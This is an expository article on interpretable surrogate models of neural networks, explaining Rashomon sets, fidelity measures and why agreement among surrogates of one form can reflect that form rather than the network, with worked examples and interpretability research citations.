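# When all interpretable surrogates of a neural network agree because of their shared form

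## What is a surrogate family, and why does agreement within it seem to be evidence?

A surrogate model is a simple model that researchers fit to imitate a neural network, or part of one, and then study in the network's place. The practice goes back at least to TREPAN, a program that Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik published in 1995 to extract decision trees from trained networks, and it now extends to large language models. Many different surrogates usually imitate the same network about equally well, so a careful analyst looks at a collection of them and trusts only what they have in common. This guards against properties that arise by accident in fitting a particular surrogate, but not against properties that all the surrogates share because of the form the analyst chose for them.

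### Fitting a simple model to a network

A trained network is a function with thousands or billions of adjustable numbers called weights, any of which may affect a given output. Nobody can tell from the weights which inputs matter or how, but a decision tree with eight leaves is simple enough for almost anyone to read.

The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes the general method for building a surrogate. The analyst picks a class of readable models $\mathcal{G}$ and searches it for a member $g$ with a low loss $L(g,f)$, which measures how far $g$ departs from the network $f$, and a low regularisation term $R(g)$, which penalises complexity. The class $\mathcal{G}$ is the surrogate family, and it consists of all models of one form, such as all linear models or all trees with at most eight leaves. These models need not share the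 network's structure, whereas pruning a network produces a smaller network.

Fidelity is the closeness of the surrogate's outputs to the network's on a stated distribution of inputs. When the outputs are numbers, the usual measure is squared error, often rescaled so that 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no better than always guessing the network's average output:

$$R^2(f,g) = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x)-g(x))^2\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(f(x))}$$

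Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, computed this fidelity score for linear surrogates of several small networks. The score was 0.92 for a network that predicts medical insurance costs, and about zero for one that had learned the wavy function $x\sin x$, which no straight line can fit. Measured against the actual insurance costs, however, the network scored 0.87 and its surrogate only 0.67, below the 0.78 of an ordinary linear regression on the same data. A surrogate can therefore be close to the network and still miss what makes the network more accurate than a linear regression. Fidelity also depends on the stated distribution. In Eshbaugh's test on Californian house prices, it was about 0.65 in the middle range of incomes and 0.29 in the lowest tenth.

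When the outputs are categories, analysts count how often the surrogate and the network give the same label. Language models require a further measure, which is easier to understand after a description of the surrogates.

### The main families

A linear surrogate multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds the results. An additive model is more flexible because it gives each input its own curve, $h_j(x_j)$, and predicts the sum of the curves. Neither form can represent an interaction, where the effect of one input depends on the value of another. Decision trees consist almost entirely of interactions. An axis-aligned tree compares one input with a threshold at each split, and every leaf at depth $d$ represents an interaction among $d$ features, as Xin, Zhong and colleagues (2022) point out in *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees*.

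These three families suit tables of data with a few dozen columns. A language model is too large for any of them, so researchers replace parts of it. The model reads text as tokens (words or fragments of words) and predicts the next one, and each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for every token, its activations. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, rebuilds those activations out of a few entries from a large dictionary. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, write the basic version as

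$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E), \qquad \hat{x} = W_D h + b_D, \qquad \text{loss} = \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert h\rVert_1$$

Here $x$ is the activation vector, and each entry of $h$ is the strength of one feature. ReLU sets negative values to zero, so most features are off at any moment. The last term is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total strength of the active features, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Researchers then try to name each feature by looking at the text that activates it.

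A transcoder has the same architecture as an SAE but a different training target. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained transcoders to predict the output of an MLP, the feed-forward block inside a layer, from its input. A transcoder therefore imitates a step of the network's computation, whereas an SAE describes a state of the network. Crosscoders, which Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, generalise both by using one dictionary to read from and write to several layers, or even several models. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads from one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and the later ones. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, replaced all the MLPs of an 18-layer model with such a transcoder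 and called the result a replacement model.

Fidelity for these modules can mean squared error on the activations, but what people mostly want to know is whether the language model still works with the module spliced in. One answer is the loss recovered,

$$\frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

where $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the model's normal next-token prediction loss, $H^*$ its loss with the reconstruction in place of the real activations, and $H_0$ its loss with the activations set to zero. If those losses were 3.0, 3.5 and 8.0, the SAE would have recovered 90% of what the activations contribute. Dunefsky and colleagues report the plain difference between the modified and the normal loss. Ameisen and colleagues also count label agreement: the most likely next token from their largest replacement model matched the original's on half of a set of test prompts, from which they had removed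 the easy ones.

A surrogate can score well on these measures and still be useless. Karvonen and colleagues observe that an infinitely wide SAE with a single active feature per input could in theory reconstruct everything perfectly. It would be a lookup table with one entry for each state of the network, and it would give no insight into those states.

### Many surrogates, equally good

Studying only one surrogate is a problem because others would have done as well. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, called this the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of one incident. He was writing about models of data, and his simplest example is a regression that may use any five of thirty variables. There are about 140,000 such subsets, and generally many of them have errors within 1% of the lowest. Breiman sketched three equations of that kind,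 and no variable appears in all three. He found the same effect in neural networks. When he trained a small one 100 times from different random starting weights, he got 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error.

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2019), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, turned the effect into an object that one can compute with. Their Rashomon set, or near-best set, contains every model in a class whose expected loss is within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of a reference model's. For surrogates the definition carries over once the loss measures distance from the network:

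$$\mathcal{R}(\varepsilon) = \{\, g \in \mathcal{G} : L(g,f) \le L(g_{\text{ref}},f) + \varepsilon \,\}$$

The reference $g_{\text{ref}}$ is usually the best surrogate the analyst has found. Some authors prefer a relative tolerance, so that $\varepsilon = 0.02$ admits every surrogate within 2% of the reference score. The sets can be enormous. Xin and colleagues wrote the first program to list a complete near-best set of sparse decision trees. On one data set of criminal records, they found about a trillion trees within 15% of the optimum.

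To measure how much good models depend on a given input, Fisher and colleagues define model reliance as a model's loss after scrambling that input across cases, divided by its loss before. A value of 1 means no reliance, and a value of 2 means that scrambling doubles the loss. Model class reliance is the range of this ratio over the near-best set. If the lowest value is large, every model in that set relies heavily on the input, and if the highest is close to 1, none relies on it much.

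### The argument from consensus

Reading a range this way already relies on a more general argument, which authors seldom write out. A property on which every member of the near-best set agrees is a consensus, and the reasoning for trusting it goes roughly like this:

1. Many surrogates in the family match the network about equally well.
2. Where they differ, fidelity gives no reason to prefer one to another, so the differences are arbitrary. They reflect the random seed, the sample of inputs or the fitting algorithm.
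3. A property that all of them share does not depend on any of those arbitrary choices.
4. The property therefore comes from the network.

Work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) shows why people find agreement persuasive. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same part of the language model Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed, and found that just 30% of the features in a dictionary of 131,000 recurred across seeds. An analyst with only one SAE cannot tell which 30%. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, studied recurrence in a smaller setting, with 96 SAEs trained on one layer of GPT-2. They counted a feature as recurring when another SAE had a feature pointing in a similar direction (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7). On average a feature recurred in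 about three quarters of the other runs, but many recurred in nearly every run and a smaller group in almost none. Deleting recurrent features damaged both the SAE's reconstruction and the language model's predictions far more than deleting four times as many unstable ones. So recurrence across seeds does identify the features that matter most for reconstruction and prediction, at least within this type of SAE.

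*Partial Order in Chaos* (Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues, 2021) turns the argument into a procedure for tabular models. Its motto is to "only consider statements on which all models with good performance agree". The statements concern feature attributions, which are scores for how much each input contributed to a particular output. SHAP, one of the attribution methods used in the paper, switches the inputs one at a time from a typical value to their actual value. Each input's score is the change in the prediction when that input is switched, averaged over all possible orders of switching.

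Their opening example uses data generated from a function of four inputs, in which $x_1$ and $x_2$ are symmetric, $x_3$ has a modest effect and $x_4$ has none. Five neural networks trained on the data all predicted well. At the point they examined, four of the five gave $x_2$ a larger attribution than $x_1$, and the exception had the second-best test error of the group. Averaging the attributions would have ranked $x_2$ first, which contradicts the symmetry of the function. Under the consensus rule, $x_1$ and $x_2$ are incomparable. Both rank above $x_3$ because all five networks placed them there, and $x_4$ is dropped because the sign of its effect differed between networks.

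Five networks are only a sample, and a sixth might have broken the consensus. To cover the entire near-best set, Laberge and colleagues recast agreement as a pair of optimisation problems. Write $\phi_i(g,x)$ for the attribution of input $i$ in model $g$. The good models all agree that the input pushes the prediction up if

$$\inf_{g \in \mathcal{R}(\varepsilon)} \phi_i(g,x) > 0$$

and they all agree that it pushes the prediction down if the highest value over the set is below zero. If the range straddles zero, the analyst makes no claim. Comparisons between two inputs work in the same way, on the difference of their attributions.

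For linear and additive models with squared error the answer is exact and cheap. The near-best coefficients fill an ellipsoid around the best-fitting vector $\omega^*$, and an attribution is a weighted sum $a^{T}\omega$ of coefficients, so its extremes are

$$a^{T}\omega^* \pm \sqrt{\varepsilon - L^*}\,\lVert A^{-1/2}a\rVert$$

In this formula, $\varepsilon$ is the highest loss allowed, $L^*$ is the lowest achievable loss, and the matrix $A$ measures how precisely the data determine each combination of coefficients. In the best-fitting model of house prices, having no garage lowered the predicted price of the cheapest house. When models with slightly more error were also allowed, the range for that attribution included zero, so the claim was dropped. Raising $\varepsilon$ can remove claims but never add them, which makes the method seem cautious.

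### What agreement cannot rule out

These precautions apply only within the family. The search for a surrogate without the shared property covers every member of $\mathcal{G}$ that fits well and nothing outside $\mathcal{G}$, so it can fail for two reasons. Either every surrogate in $\mathcal{G}$ without the property fits the network badly, or $\mathcal{G}$ contains no such surrogate. The argument from consensus infers that the property is due to the network because it is independent of the seed, the sample and the algorithm. This inference ignores the one choice that all the surrogates share, which is $\mathcal{G}$ itself. In the main experiment of Gerasimov and colleagues, for instance, all 96 SAEs had the same dictionary size and the same limit of 64 active features, so recurrence across them is not evidence of what a different limit would have produced.

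Fisher and colleagues applied their method to COMPAS, a proprietary program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, by fitting a flexible class of models to its published scores. They acknowledge that their range is sure to contain COMPAS's own reliance on race and sex only if at least one well-fitting model in the class relies on them to the same degree as COMPAS does. That is an assumption about the family, and good fit does not establish it. The class may mix several model forms, which makes the assumption easier to believe. Laberge and colleagues repeated the exercise on two defendants with different scores. All their near-best models agreed that age raised the younger man's score relative to the older man's, but they disagreed even about the direction of the effect of race. The team warned against taking either result as a fact about COMPAS, because it uses 137 factors and their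 models used only seven.

A property that the form of the family forces on every member passes the consensus test just as easily as one selected by the fit to the network. For example, no linear surrogate of any network shows interactions between inputs, because a weighted sum has no interaction terms. If the network computes only $x_1 x_2$, all its near-best linear surrogates, at any tolerance, will still give $x_1$ an effect that does not depend on $x_2$.

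## How can every faithful surrogate agree on something false?

A false consensus among surrogates is more dangerous when they fit well. Linear surrogates of $x_1x_2$ fit so badly that they would mislead few analysts. If each input is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, the best linear surrogate is the constant 0, which has a fidelity score of zero.

### Forced, fit-selected and spurious

Let $\mathcal{R}_f$ be the near-best set for a network $f$, a family $\mathcal{G}$ and a tolerance. Suppose every surrogate in $\mathcal{R}_f$ has some property $P$.

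- $P$ is a forced property if every $g \in \mathcal{G}$ has it, whatever network the surrogates imitate.
- $P$ is a fit-selected property if at least one $g \in \mathcal{G}$ lacks it but every member of $\mathcal{R}_f$ has it.

Forced properties depend only on the surrogate family, so an analyst can often derive them before fitting any surrogates. Fit-selected properties also depend on the network, the input distribution and the tolerance.

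A consensus is spurious if the family's form would produce it whether or not the network has the property. Every consensus on a forced property is therefore spurious, but it may still be true. For example, if a network computes $2x_1 + x_2$, its linear surrogates correctly show no interaction. But linear surrogates show no interaction for any network, so their agreement isn't evidence that this one has none.

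The criterion behind this verdict applies to surrogates of every kind. Agreement is evidence for a property only so far as the surrogates would have reported otherwise had the network lacked it. The philosopher Deborah Mayo defends a general version of this rule for statistics. According to Mayo (2019), in *Severe Testing*, a conjecture that survives because nobody did anything likely to refute it has not passed a severe test. The same idea can take the form of a ratio:

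$$\frac{\Pr(\text{consensus on } P \mid f \text{ has } P)}{\Pr(\text{consensus on } P \mid f \text{ lacks } P)}$$

For a forced property, both probabilities are 1, so the consensus does not change the odds. For a fit-selected property, their ratio may be large or close to 1, depending on what the networks without $P$ are like. Mayo distinguishes well-tested claims from probable ones, but her approach and the probabilistic one agree about forced properties.

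Philosophers of science have debated a similar problem in scientific modelling. The biologist Richard Levins argued in 1966 that a result is trustworthy if several models with different simplifications all lead to it, and he called such a truth "the intersection of independent lies". *Robustness analysis* (Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen, 2023) reviews the long dispute that followed. Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected that the agreement might reflect something the modelling frameworks share rather than anything in the world. Jaakko Kuorikoski and colleagues replied that agreement at least shows that a result does not depend on the particular assumptions the modellers varied. When surrogates differ only in their random seed, their agreement shows that the result does not depend on the seed, but it might still reflect the form they share.

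Harris (2021), in *The epistemic value of independent lies*, compares scientific models with bathroom scales. Someone who reads 300 pounds on several scales from different manufacturers can reasonably believe it, because the scales are unlikely to share a fault and the person's weight causes each reading. Harris argues that scientific models lack this causal link to the thing they describe. Surrogates are more like scales, since the network's outputs determine their parameters during fitting. But the outputs can only influence properties that vary within the surrogate family. Every surrogate in the family will have a forced property, whatever the network's outputs are.

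### A worked example

Let the network compute

$$f(x_1,x_2) = x_1 + 0.3\,x_1x_2,$$

where both inputs are $+1$ or $-1$, equally likely and independent. When $x_1 = +1$, switching $x_2$ from $-1$ to $+1$ raises the output from 0.7 to 1.3. When $x_1 = -1$, the same switch lowers it from $-0.7$ to $-1.3$.

A linear surrogate has the form $g = a + bx_1 + cx_2$. With these inputs, the terms $1$, $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_1x_2$ are uncorrelated, so the squared error has no cross terms:

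$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f-g)^2\big] = a^2 + (1-b)^2 + c^2 + 0.09$$

The 0.09 comes from the interaction, and no choice of coefficients changes it. The other terms vanish when $a = 0$, $b = 1$ and $c = 0$, so the best linear surrogate is $x_1$.

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Network $f$ | Best linear surrogate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $+1$ | $+1$ | 1.3 | 1 | 0.3 |
| $+1$ | $-1$ | 0.7 | 1 | $-0.3$ |
| $-1$ | $+1$ | $-1.3$ | $-1$ | $-0.3$ |
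| $-1$ | $-1$ | $-0.7$ | $-1$ | 0.3 |

The variance of $f$ is 1.09, so the fidelity score is $1 - 0.09/1.09$, or about 0.92. That is as high as the score Eshbaugh found for the network that predicts insurance costs. The surrogate also has the same sign as $f$ on every input, so if the sign of the output determined the decision, the surrogate and the network would always give the same one.

If we accept every linear surrogate with an error of at most 0.10, the formula requires $a^2 + (1-b)^2 + c^2 \le 0.01$, so $c$ lies between $-0.1$ and $0.1$. Flipping $x_2$ changes a surrogate's output by $2|c|$, which is at most 0.2, but the same flip always changes the network's output by 0.6. This near-best set contains infinitely many surrogates, and all of them understate the effect of $x_2$ by a factor of at least three.

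The faithful surrogates agree on two false claims, that there is no interaction and that $x_2$ hardly matters. The first is forced, but the second is fit-selected, because the family does contain models in which $x_2$ matters. One of them is $x_1 + 0.3x_2$, where flipping $x_2$ changes the output by 0.6, the correct amount. Its error is 0.18, twice the minimum, because it gets the direction of the effect wrong whenever $x_1 = -1$. Choosing the closest fit therefore favours a linear model with no $x_2$ effect over one with an effect of the right size.

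The coefficient of zero correctly gives the average of $+0.6$ and $-0.6$. The mistake is to conclude from an average effect of zero that the input is unimportant. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) separates the two ideas that the analyst has confused. It reports that some authors call an explanation faithful when its outputs approximate the model's, and others when it neither misses important features nor includes unimportant ones. The surrogate $x_1$ does well by the first standard but fails the second because it misses $x_2$.

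To apply the evidential criterion, compare $f$ with two other networks. The first computes $x_1$ and ignores $x_2$. Its linear surrogates with an error of at most 0.01 are the same models as the linear surrogates of $f$ with an error of at most 0.10, so an analyst who saw the models but not their errors could not tell which of the two networks they came from. The second network computes $x_1 + 0.3x_2$. Its linear surrogates within the same margin, 0.01 above the minimum error, have $x_2$ coefficients between 0.2 and 0.4, so they would have shown the effect. The consensus that $x_2$ hardly matters is therefore good evidence against a steady effect of $x_2$, but no evidence against an effect that changes direction with $x_1$. Whether a fit-selected consensus is spurious thus depends on which networks the analyst needs to tell apart. The next section examines a surrogate for the same $f$, a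 decision tree with three leaves, that does give $x_2$ an effect.

### When fidelity does protect

Close fidelity can rule out errors like these, provided that it is fidelity in the worst case. Suppose the surrogate is never off by more than $\delta$, so that $|f(x)-g(x)| \le \delta$ for every input. The effect of a flip from $x$ to $x'$ is a difference between two outputs, each of which may be off by $\delta$. Therefore

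$$\big|\,[f(x')-f(x)] - [g(x')-g(x)]\,\big| \le 2\delta.$$

A similar bound holds for interactions. The usual measure is a contrast over four points,

$$I(f) = f(+1,+1) - f(+1,-1) - f(-1,+1) + f(-1,-1),$$

which is the amount by which the effect of $x_2$ changes when $x_1$ changes. It is zero for every additive model. Since it combines four outputs, the surrogate's contrast differs from the network's by at most $4\delta$.

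In the worked example, $\delta$ is 0.3. The best linear surrogate gives 0 for both the effect of flipping $x_2$ and the contrast, but the true values are 0.6 and $1.3 - 0.7 + 1.3 - 0.7 = 1.2$. Both errors equal their bounds, so no tighter bound can hold in general.

When $\delta$ is known, even a forced property is informative. If a linear surrogate is within $\delta = 0.01$ of a network on every input, the network's contrast is at most 0.04 in size, so the analyst can call the network nearly additive. The evidence for this is the value of $\delta$, which a single surrogate can supply, and agreement from other surrogates adds nothing to it. The bound also implies that no additive model can come closer than 0.3 to $f$ on all four inputs, because the contrast of $f$ is 1.2.

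In practice, analysts rarely know $\delta$. The usual fidelity scores are averages, which can be small even when errors on rare inputs are large. If the root-mean-square error is $r$, the error on an input that occurs with probability $p$ can be as large as $r/\sqrt{p}$. With $r = 0.3$, the error on an input that occurs once in 10,000 could be 30. The inputs with large errors may also belong mostly to one group of people. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022) gives the example of a linear explanation that closely matches a black-box model's decisions for one group but not for another, a gap that an overall average can conceal.

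Checking more inputs helps, but it gives only the largest error found so far, which may be smaller than $\delta$. A network with just 30 binary inputs has more than a billion combinations to check. The bound on a flip also requires the surrogate to be accurate both before and after the flip. Changing one column of a record can produce a combination that never occurs in the data, where nobody has measured fidelity.

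### More data, more seeds and tighter tolerances

Fitting surrogates to more data may not correct a false consensus. The network can label as many inputs as the analyst supplies, but as the sample grows, a fitted surrogate approaches the best member of its family, which may be far from the network. *Models as Approximations II* (Buja, Berk and colleagues, 2016) builds a theory of regression on this point. It treats a fitted coefficient as an estimate of the best approximation that the chosen form allows, whether or not that form is correct.

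In the worked example, that best approximation is $x_1$. In a random sample of $n$ inputs, the fitted coefficient of $x_2$ typically differs from zero by about $0.3/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.03 for 100 inputs and 0.003 for 10,000. With more data, the surrogates therefore agree more closely that $x_2$ has no effect. *Can we Agree?* (2023) reports that the explanations of different near-best models converge once the sample is large enough. This convergence shows that sampling noise no longer matters, but models that share a form could also converge on a wrong answer.

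Buja and colleagues attribute variation in estimates between samples to noise in the responses and to the combination of random inputs with a model of the wrong form. A network that always gives the same output for the same input has no noise. If the family contained such a network, any adequate sample would yield exactly the same coefficients, so even small fluctuations that disappear with more data show that the family does not contain it.

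The best approximation also depends on which inputs the analyst samples. *Models as Approximations I* (2014) proves that least-squares coefficients are the same for every input distribution if and only if the true function is linear. Suppose that $x_1$ is $+1$ in 90% of cases, while the network and everything else in the example stay the same. The best coefficient for $x_2$ is then 0.24, and the fidelity score is about 0.93. If $x_1$ is instead $-1$ in 90% of cases, the score is the same but the coefficient is $-0.24$. Every surrogate whose error is within 0.01 of the minimum has $x_2$ raising the output in the first case and lowering it in the second.

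More seeds do not help either. Linear regression has a single best solution, so every seed gives the same surrogate. In families with many good solutions, such as sparse autoencoders, new seeds give new surrogates, but these still come from $\mathcal{G}$ and so have all its forced properties. If a property is fit-selected, every near-best surrogate has it, whichever seed produced it.

A tighter tolerance can make matters worse. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, measure the tolerance from the best model in the class, so reducing it shrinks the near-best set around that model without bringing the set closer to the network. In the example, the greatest possible effect of flipping $x_2$ falls from 0.2 to 0.02 when the margin is reduced from 0.01 to 0.0001, although the true effect is 0.6. With an absolute limit on the error, as Laberge and colleagues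 note, the near-best set is empty if the limit is below the family's lowest error. An analyst who set the limit at 0.08 would find no linear surrogate of $f$ that met it, which would be more useful than the consensus at 0.10 because it would show that the family cannot match the network that closely.

Changing the family of surrogates removes the mistake. If we add a term $d\,x_1x_2$ to the linear surrogates, the squared error becomes $a^2 + (1-b)^2 + c^2 + (0.3-d)^2$. The lowest squared error is then zero, and every surrogate with a squared error of at most 0.01 has $d$ between 0.2 and 0.4, so they all show an interaction, even though the larger family still contains every linear model. This consensus meets the evidential criterion, because a network without the interaction would have led to values of $d$ near zero. However, the analyst has to think of adding the term, whereas querying the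 network directly, as a later section discusses, would reveal the interaction after four evaluations.

### Behaviour and mechanism

All the errors so far concern the network's behaviour, meaning its output for each input. The size of a flip's effect and the presence of an interaction are facts about behaviour, so we can determine them from enough outputs, and a surrogate with $\delta = 0$ gets them all right. Many people who study networks want to know about mechanism instead. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) follows the philosophy of science in defining a mechanism as a set of entities and activities organised to produce some phenomenon. We cannot settle claims about mechanism from outputs alone. A decision tree that matched a network on every input would still work by comparing inputs with thresholds, because all trees do, and the match would be no evidence that the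 network works that way.

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, constructed two systems whose output probabilities are identical for every input at the delay where the experimenters read the output. One is a recurrent network, in which four noisy units feed into one another, and the other is a chain that passes signals in one direction only. Integrated information, a measure of how much a system's parts constrain one another beyond what they would do separately, is 0.28 bits for the recurrent network and zero for the chain. No number of input–output trials can tell the systems apart, but recordings from one internal unit favour the correct system by 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

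He and colleagues also prove that every recurrent network has a one-directional twin with the same input–output behaviour at any chosen delay, and that the twin's integrated information is zero. An analyst who used only one-directional surrogates could therefore match a recurrent network perfectly and find that every surrogate had zero integrated information. The surrogates' one-directional form would force that result, which would be false for the network above. The bounds from $\delta$ would not prevent this error, because they apply to differences between outputs.

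Ordinary training produces such differences too. He and colleagues trained 30 small recurrent networks to report whether a sequence contains an odd number of ones, and all 30 reached 100% accuracy. They then looked for the smallest group of hidden units that carried the answer by replacing the units' activations with those from another input and checking whether the output changed to match. Ten networks needed two units, nineteen needed three, and one needed four. The team found similar variation in attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, among language models from a single family that were all at least 99.9% accurate at recalling capital cities. The model with 1.5 billion parameters needed exactly two heads, while those with 0.5 and 3 billion needed exactly three.

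But access to a network's internals does not guarantee a unique explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to examine every subnetwork, and they found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. They could read each one as a circuit of logic gates in more than 500 ways on average. They also took two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network where each algorithm's intermediate steps might occur. Both algorithms passed a strict causal test, in which changing a step in the algorithm and the matching activations in the network always had the same effect. They found 159 such matches.

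These networks are tiny, and Méloux and colleagues found fewer explanations when they trained a network on several tasks at once. But they also found more explanations in larger networks, and they argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at the scale of language models has to show why. They discuss the reply that an explanation need not be unique if it predicts the network's behaviour and lets people control it. That is reasonable when prediction and control are the aim, but people who give this reply can no longer claim to have found the mechanism.

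Weaker claims about mechanism are easier to establish. "This is the circuit" is true only if there is no other, while one example is enough to establish that "some group of at most two heads is enough", even if other groups would also do. He and colleagues registered 223 claims of the weaker kind about seven language models before testing them, and interventions on the models confirmed 220.

Fitting surrogates to a network's internals narrows the gap between behaviour and mechanism but doesn't close it. A transcoder can give evidence about what a feed-forward block contributes to the whole model, but agreement among transcoders that match the block's outputs equally well doesn't show how its neurons produce that contribution. Even a surrogate of the right form, fitted to internal data, can fail if the quantity of interest is unstable. Integrated information, for example, jumps abruptly at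 certain settings of a network's parameters. In a study by He and colleagues, surrogates with exactly the right structure, fitted to a quarter of a million observed changes of internal state, made almost perfect predictions. In 1% of the fits, the integrated information was still wrong by more than 20%.

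## What do linear, additive and tree surrogates report about almost any network?

Linear models, additive models and decision trees each force different properties on a surrogate, and their form also influences which other properties it gets from being fitted to the network. An additive model without interaction terms may represent an interaction in the network as a bend in a curve. Decision trees can hardly avoid interactions, so they may show one where the network has none.

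### Linear surrogates

The form of a linear surrogate rules out interactions and forces constant effects, so raising an input by one unit changes the output by the same amount whatever the input's starting value. The signs, sizes and ranking of the weights can depend on the fit to the network. Users usually see the weights as a bar chart with one bar per input. If the bar for income has a length of 0.2, the chart doesn't show whether income would have mattered more for a different applicant.

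Many analysts use linear surrogates without calling them that, through attribution methods that explain one output at a time. LIME alters copies of an input, records the network's output for each and fits a weighted linear regression to the results. KernelSHAP estimates SHAP values by a similar regression, and occlusion removes inputs one at a time. Other methods use the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as each input changes. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. Integrated gradients averages it along a straight line from a baseline to the input, then multiplies by the input.

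Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, proved that eight such methods follow the same recipe. Each one finds

$$g^* = \arg\min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \mathcal{Z}}\; \ell(f, g, x_0, \xi)$$

where $x_0$ is the input to explain, $\xi$ is a random alteration of it, and the loss $\ell$ measures the mismatch between surrogate and network. The distribution $\mathcal{Z}$ of the alterations defines the neighbourhood in which the surrogate has to fit. For all eight methods, $\mathcal{G}$ is the class of linear models.

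| Method | How it alters the input | What the linear model has to match |
|---|---|---|
| C-LIME | Adds random noise | Outputs |
| SmoothGrad | Adds random noise | Gradients |
| Plain gradients | Adds noise of vanishing size | Gradients |
| Integrated gradients | Scales the whole input by a random factor between 0 and 1 | Gradients |
| Gradient × input | Scales the whole input by a factor close to 1 | Gradients |
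| LIME | Switches off random subsets, favouring copies close to the original | Outputs |
| KernelSHAP | Switches off random subsets, weighted by a rule from game theory | Outputs |
| Occlusion | Switches inputs one at a time | Outputs |

A linear model's gradient is the same everywhere and equals its weights. SmoothGrad averages a network's gradient over noisy copies of an input $x_0$, and this average is the constant closest to the varying gradient in squared error. SmoothGrad therefore gives the weights of the linear model whose gradient best matches the network's around $x_0$. As the noise shrinks to zero, the average becomes the plain gradient at $x_0$.

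*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), which introduced SHAP, had already shown that six methods all explain a prediction with a linear function of on/off variables. Han and colleagues brought gradient methods into the same framework. Some popular methods remain outside it, including Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation and DeepLIFT.

Suppose a network computes $x_1x_2$ and we explain its output at $(1,1)$, where "off" means zero. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad, gradient × input and occlusion all give each input a score of 1. Integrated gradients and KernelSHAP give each a score of ½, as does LIME if it weights all the on/off combinations equally. All seven methods correctly give the inputs equal, positive scores, but they also present them as separate contributions, when neither input has any effect while the other is off. The only sign of this dependence is that the scores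 differ in size between methods, because for the additive network $x_1 + x_2$ every method would give each input a score of 1.

The same thing happens with images. *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) analyses LIME on a detector that outputs 1 only if every pixel of a certain shape is bright. LIME first divides the image into patches of similar colour. If the shape spans $p$ patches, each receives a weight of about $1/2^{p-1}$, which is ½ for two patches and 0.06 for five, although blacking out any one of them would turn the detector off. LIME highlights the right patches, which Garreau and Mardaoui find reassuring, but five small, equal weights don't show whether the network needs all five patches or adds up a little evidence from each.

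Han and colleagues compared explanations of a network that predicts life expectancy from 20 statistics about a country. The explanations fell into two clusters, one containing plain gradients and SmoothGrad and the other containing LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient × input. Their theory predicts this split. When the network is linear, the first two methods return its weights, while the other five return each weight multiplied by the input's value. An analyst who finds that those five agree has therefore learned little more than any one of them would have shown.

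They also proved a limit on what any single explanation can do. Let

$$d(f,\mathcal{G}) = \min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \max_{x} \ell(f,g,x)$$

be the smallest worst-case loss that any surrogate in the family achieves over all inputs. However well an explanation fits its own neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood where its loss is at least $d(f,\mathcal{G})$. The proof is short. The explanation belongs to $\mathcal{G}$, so its worst loss over all inputs cannot be below the minimum, and any neighbourhood that includes its worst input will do.

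The network $f = x_1 + 0.3x_1x_2$ from the previous section illustrates the theorem. The linear model $x_1 + 0.3x_2$ matches the network perfectly when $x_1 = +1$ but is off by 0.6 when $x_1 = -1$, where the perfect match is $x_1 - 0.3x_2$. Two analysts who each chose one of these neighbourhoods would both report perfect fidelity but disagree about the direction of the effect of $x_2$.

Each of those explanations has constant effects because its form requires them, but the change from $+0.3$ to $-0.3$ comes from the network. Comparing one method's explanations at many inputs is therefore more informative than comparing many methods at one input.

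A test of these methods can favor the ones that alter inputs in the same way as the test does. Han and colleagues altered the inputs that each method ranked as least important and measured how much the output changed. When they set those inputs to zero, the larger cluster did best, and when they added continuous noise, plain gradients and SmoothGrad did best.

### Additive surrogates

An additive surrogate has a curve for each input instead of a weight, so an input's effect can vary with its value. The fit to the network can determine whether a curve rises, bends or levels off, but the additive form still rules out interactions, so every case has the same curve for a given input. The user sees one plot per input, and together the plots look like a complete account of the network.

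The additive form also makes some guarantees easier to compute. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli and Elboher, 2026) studies explanations that provably consist of a minimal set of inputs sufficient to fix the output. These are intractable to find for general networks but easier to find for neural additive models, which give each input its own small network. Allowing interactions among even a fixed number of inputs makes exponential computation unavoidable in the worst case.

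When the inputs are independent, the best curve for input $j$ under squared error is the network's average output at each value of that input, measured from the overall average:

$$h_j(x_j) = \mathbb{E}[f(x) \mid x_j] - \mathbb{E}[f(x)]$$

An interaction can affect the curve only through this average. If the interaction averages to zero, the surrogate drops it; otherwise, the curve absorbs part of it.

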